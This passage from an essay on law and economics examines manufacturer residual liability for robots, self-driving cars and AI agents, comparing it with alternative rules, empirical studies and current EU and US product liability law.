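The operator then pays $15 per use, including the cost of care, and stops at 100 uses. Guerra and colleagues call this a "percolation effect". It works only if the manufacturer can track use, for example by recording a car's mileage or the number of operations a surgical robot performs.

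They considered placing residual liability on operators instead. Operators would then have a direct reason to limit their use, but they would find it harder to pass an incentive for safety back to manufacturers, because buyers can't judge a robot's safety as easily as manufacturers can measure its use.

The fee should also encourage operators to replace dangerous robots, starting with the operators who use them most. Manufacturers would have reasons to update older models or lease robots instead of selling them. But a manufacturer that has gone out of business can't respond to these incentives. Guerra and colleagues suggest that courts could then treat using an obsolete robot as negligence, or that inspectors could ban its use.

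### Problems with the market argument

Guerra and colleagues argue that safer robots will also be cheaper under MRL, but their model supports this only up to the best level of safety. In the example, raising safety spending from $500 to $1,000 reduces the manufacturer's total cost by $500. Raising it further to $2,000 makes the robot safer but increases the total cost by $500.

Their price formula also appears to be mistaken. They say a competitive manufacturer would set the price at its marginal cost, *wzpL/r²*, but this expression is the saving in claims from another dollar of safety spending, not the cost of making another robot. It equals 1 at the best level of spending, so the formula would price every robot at one dollar, however dangerous it was.

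MRL can still work despite this mistake. In the example, a manufacturer could charge $1,000 for the robot and $10 a use, for a total of $2,000 over 100 uses. A competitor that spent only $500 on safety would have to charge $500 and $20 a use, for a total of $2,500. Buyers would choose the safer robot if they compared total costs, even if they knew nothing about its safety. They might choose badly if they looked only at the purchase price, or if the manufacturer could raise the fee later.

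Market prices also do little to influence how much time victims spend near robots. A taxi passenger may pay for some of the risk through the fare, but a pedestrian pays the manufacturer nothing. If the victim in the example spent twice as much time near the robot, expected harm would double to $2,000 at the same level of safety spending. The manufacturer would bear the extra cost and pass it on to the operator. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this and call MRL a second-best solution. They assume that victims' activity usually matters less than robot safety and operators' activity, but give no evidence. They accept that another rule might be better where victims' activity is the main source of risk.

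The manufacturer must also be able to pay for the harm. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovač, 2021) argues that liability gives too little incentive for safety when the people responsible for AI cannot cover the harm, and that safety regulation is therefore necessary. The article predates MRL, but the problem applies to MRL too. If the manufacturer in the example could pay only $25,000 of a $100,000 loss, it would minimise its own costs by spending $500 on safety instead of $1,000.

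### Shavell's and Talley's alternatives

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considered a future in which all cars drive themselves. He proposed that manufacturers be strictly liable but pay damages to the state instead of the victim.

Suppose two of these cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. The accident costs $50,000, but without liability each owner considers only their own loss. Manufacturers who have to compensate the owners will recover the money through mileage fees. Each owner then pays an average of $25,000 in fees per accident but gets their own loss back, so they still bear only half the total cost. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, each owner bears both the $25,000 in fees and their own $25,000 loss, so they have a reason to consider the full $50,000 when choosing a car and deciding how far to travel.

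Guerra and colleagues reply that MRL compensates victims, which is fairer and gives them a reason to sue. These are real advantages, although under Shavell's rule victims could buy insurance and the state could investigate accidents itself. But Guerra and colleagues don't answer Shavell's main objection to ordinary manufacturer liability. They acknowledge that MRL becomes ordinary manufacturer liability if both sides use fully automated robots, so the objection would then apply in full. MRL is easier to defend when a robot injures a pedestrian, although paying damages to the state would still do more to discourage pedestrians from taking risks.

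Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, thought that existing types of rule could work with some reform. In *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, Talley (2019) studied the period when self-driving cars share the road with people. He argued that courts should examine how the manufacturer designed the software, because it makes little sense to ask whether the software took due care at the moment of an accident. Courts should continue to require care from people, but they might need to adjust that standard too, because a pedestrian who recognises a self-driving car might step in front of it, expecting it to stop.

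Guerra and colleagues consider MRL simpler and more practical. It does avoid the question of whether the manufacturer did enough research. But Talley also found that strict liability with a defence against careless victims could discourage people from adopting self-driving cars, because the injurer's side would bear the residual liability. MRL could have the same effect.

In the earlier example of automatic braking, the manufacturer would pass on the $2 of expected harm that the system leaves under MRL, so the driver would pay $4 a trip instead of $2. An ordinary car costs a careful driver only $3 under negligence, so the driver would keep it, even though its total cost is higher. MRL gives robot owners a reason to upgrade, but it could discourage other people from buying their first robot. Making ordinary drivers strictly liable too would remove this bias.

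### What happens without an operator?

MRL assumes that a person has some control over the robot, even if they only maintain it and respond to warnings. Without an operator, it becomes strict manufacturer liability with a defence against claims by careless victims. The manufacturer would still have a reason to improve safety, but the parts of the model about the operator's care would no longer matter.

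Many AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, fall somewhere in between. A user may not watch an agent work but still chooses its tasks and which accounts it can use. Under MRL, a user might be negligent for giving an agent access to a bank account it didn't need. If the user took reasonable precautions and the agent still harmed someone, the developer would pay. As agents needed less supervision, users would owe less care and developers would be responsible for more of the accidents.

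Deciding who counts as the manufacturer would be harder. Guerra and colleagues treat the manufacturer as a single company and leave the division of liability between manufacturers and programmers to later research. With an AI agent, one company may supply the model, another the application and a third the tools it uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any of these parties will invest too little in safety if it faces no liability for failures it could prevent. Making only the model developer liable could leave the others with too little reason to be careful, unless contracts passed the cost on to them.

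Evidence may be less of a problem. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install devices such as black boxes and decision logs, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the operator or, in some versions of the rule, the victim was negligent. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or the company deploying an AI system controlled the logs. MRL partly addresses this by making the manufacturer pay if nobody can prove negligence. But a manufacturer could design its logs to capture users' mistakes and omit the circumstances that explain them.

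### How other scholars have responded

The University of Bologna's undated record of the paper by Guerra and colleagues lists 13 citations in Scopus and 10 in Web of Science, two academic databases. Parisi (2023) extended the idea in *Liability or No Liability?*, arguing that the operators of toll roads and swimming pools could also pay for accidents when neither the injurer nor the victim was negligent. He credited Guerra and Pi with helping to develop the original rule.

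No one appears to have tested MRL directly. The closest work is *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), a theoretical study of experts, such as doctors, who rely on AI that sometimes produces false information. Under one rule in the study, the developer is liable if the expert checks the AI's output, and otherwise the expert is liable. The paper doesn't use the term MRL, but the rule is similar if checking counts as due care.

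They found that experts would check too much to avoid liability. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a recommendation is a hallucination that will cause $100,000 of harm. A doctor who doesn't check it faces $2,000 of expected liability. If checking catches 80% of hallucinations, a doctor who would go ahead with the treatment whatever they found could still reduce that to $1,600 by checking, because the developer pays for the hallucinations the doctor misses. The doctor would therefore be willing to spend up to $400 on a check that wouldn't change the treatment.

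De Chiara and colleagues also found that experts would stop checking once the AI was accurate enough. The experts would then be liable for any harm, and the developer would have no financial reason to improve the AI further.

Both results depend on a fixed duty to check. Under MRL, due care should include checking only when the benefit justifies the burden. A doctor who reasonably relied on a very accurate system would not be negligent, so the developer would pay. The study is therefore better evidence against applying MRL rigidly than against the rule itself. Courts could still create these problems by requiring professionals to check every time.

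The argument also depends on competition. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a monopoly that makes robots with both autonomous and human-controlled modes. They found that various combinations of negligence and strict liability produced the right levels of care and maintenance, but generally not the right number of robots or amount of research. They did not model MRL exactly, but their results suggest that it may not have the same benefits in a market with one dominant manufacturer.

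MRL also depends on courts identifying negligence correctly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied how mock jurors assigned blame for harm involving generative AI. About a third of them blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. When they had to reassign that blame, they often moved some of it to the user or victim. If real jurors did the same under MRL, they might wrongly find a user negligent and free the manufacturer from liability. The victim could then go without compensation if the user had little money.

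### Comparison with current law

MRL would make manufacturers liable in some cases where current law doesn't, because product liability in the United States and Europe generally requires a defect and MRL does not.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive brings the law somewhat closer to MRL by treating software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove that the producer was at fault, but they must still prove a defect. The EU has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, which De Chiara and colleagues say would have presumed that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of harm.

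MRL is more lenient than current US law towards manufacturers when operators are careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers in the United States must design their products to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under MRL, the manufacturer could escape liability if a driver fell asleep while supervising a self-driving car, even if it knew that drivers often did so. The model avoids this problem by predicting that operators will always take due care, but in practice some won't. If the manufacturer in the example could blame operators for half of the expected harm, its best level of safety spending would fall from $1,000 to about $707. A version of MRL that kept the duty to design for foreseeable misuse would be safer.

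Recent American proposals don't agree on a single rule. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argued that courts can handle many AI cases with existing principles or small changes to them. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the type of AI and harm. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch also used law and economics and found that AI agents disrupt existing liability law less than many scholars assume. If they are right, MRL may be most useful for the narrower group of accidents in which a person shares control with a robot, nobody was negligent and the victim cannot prove a defect.
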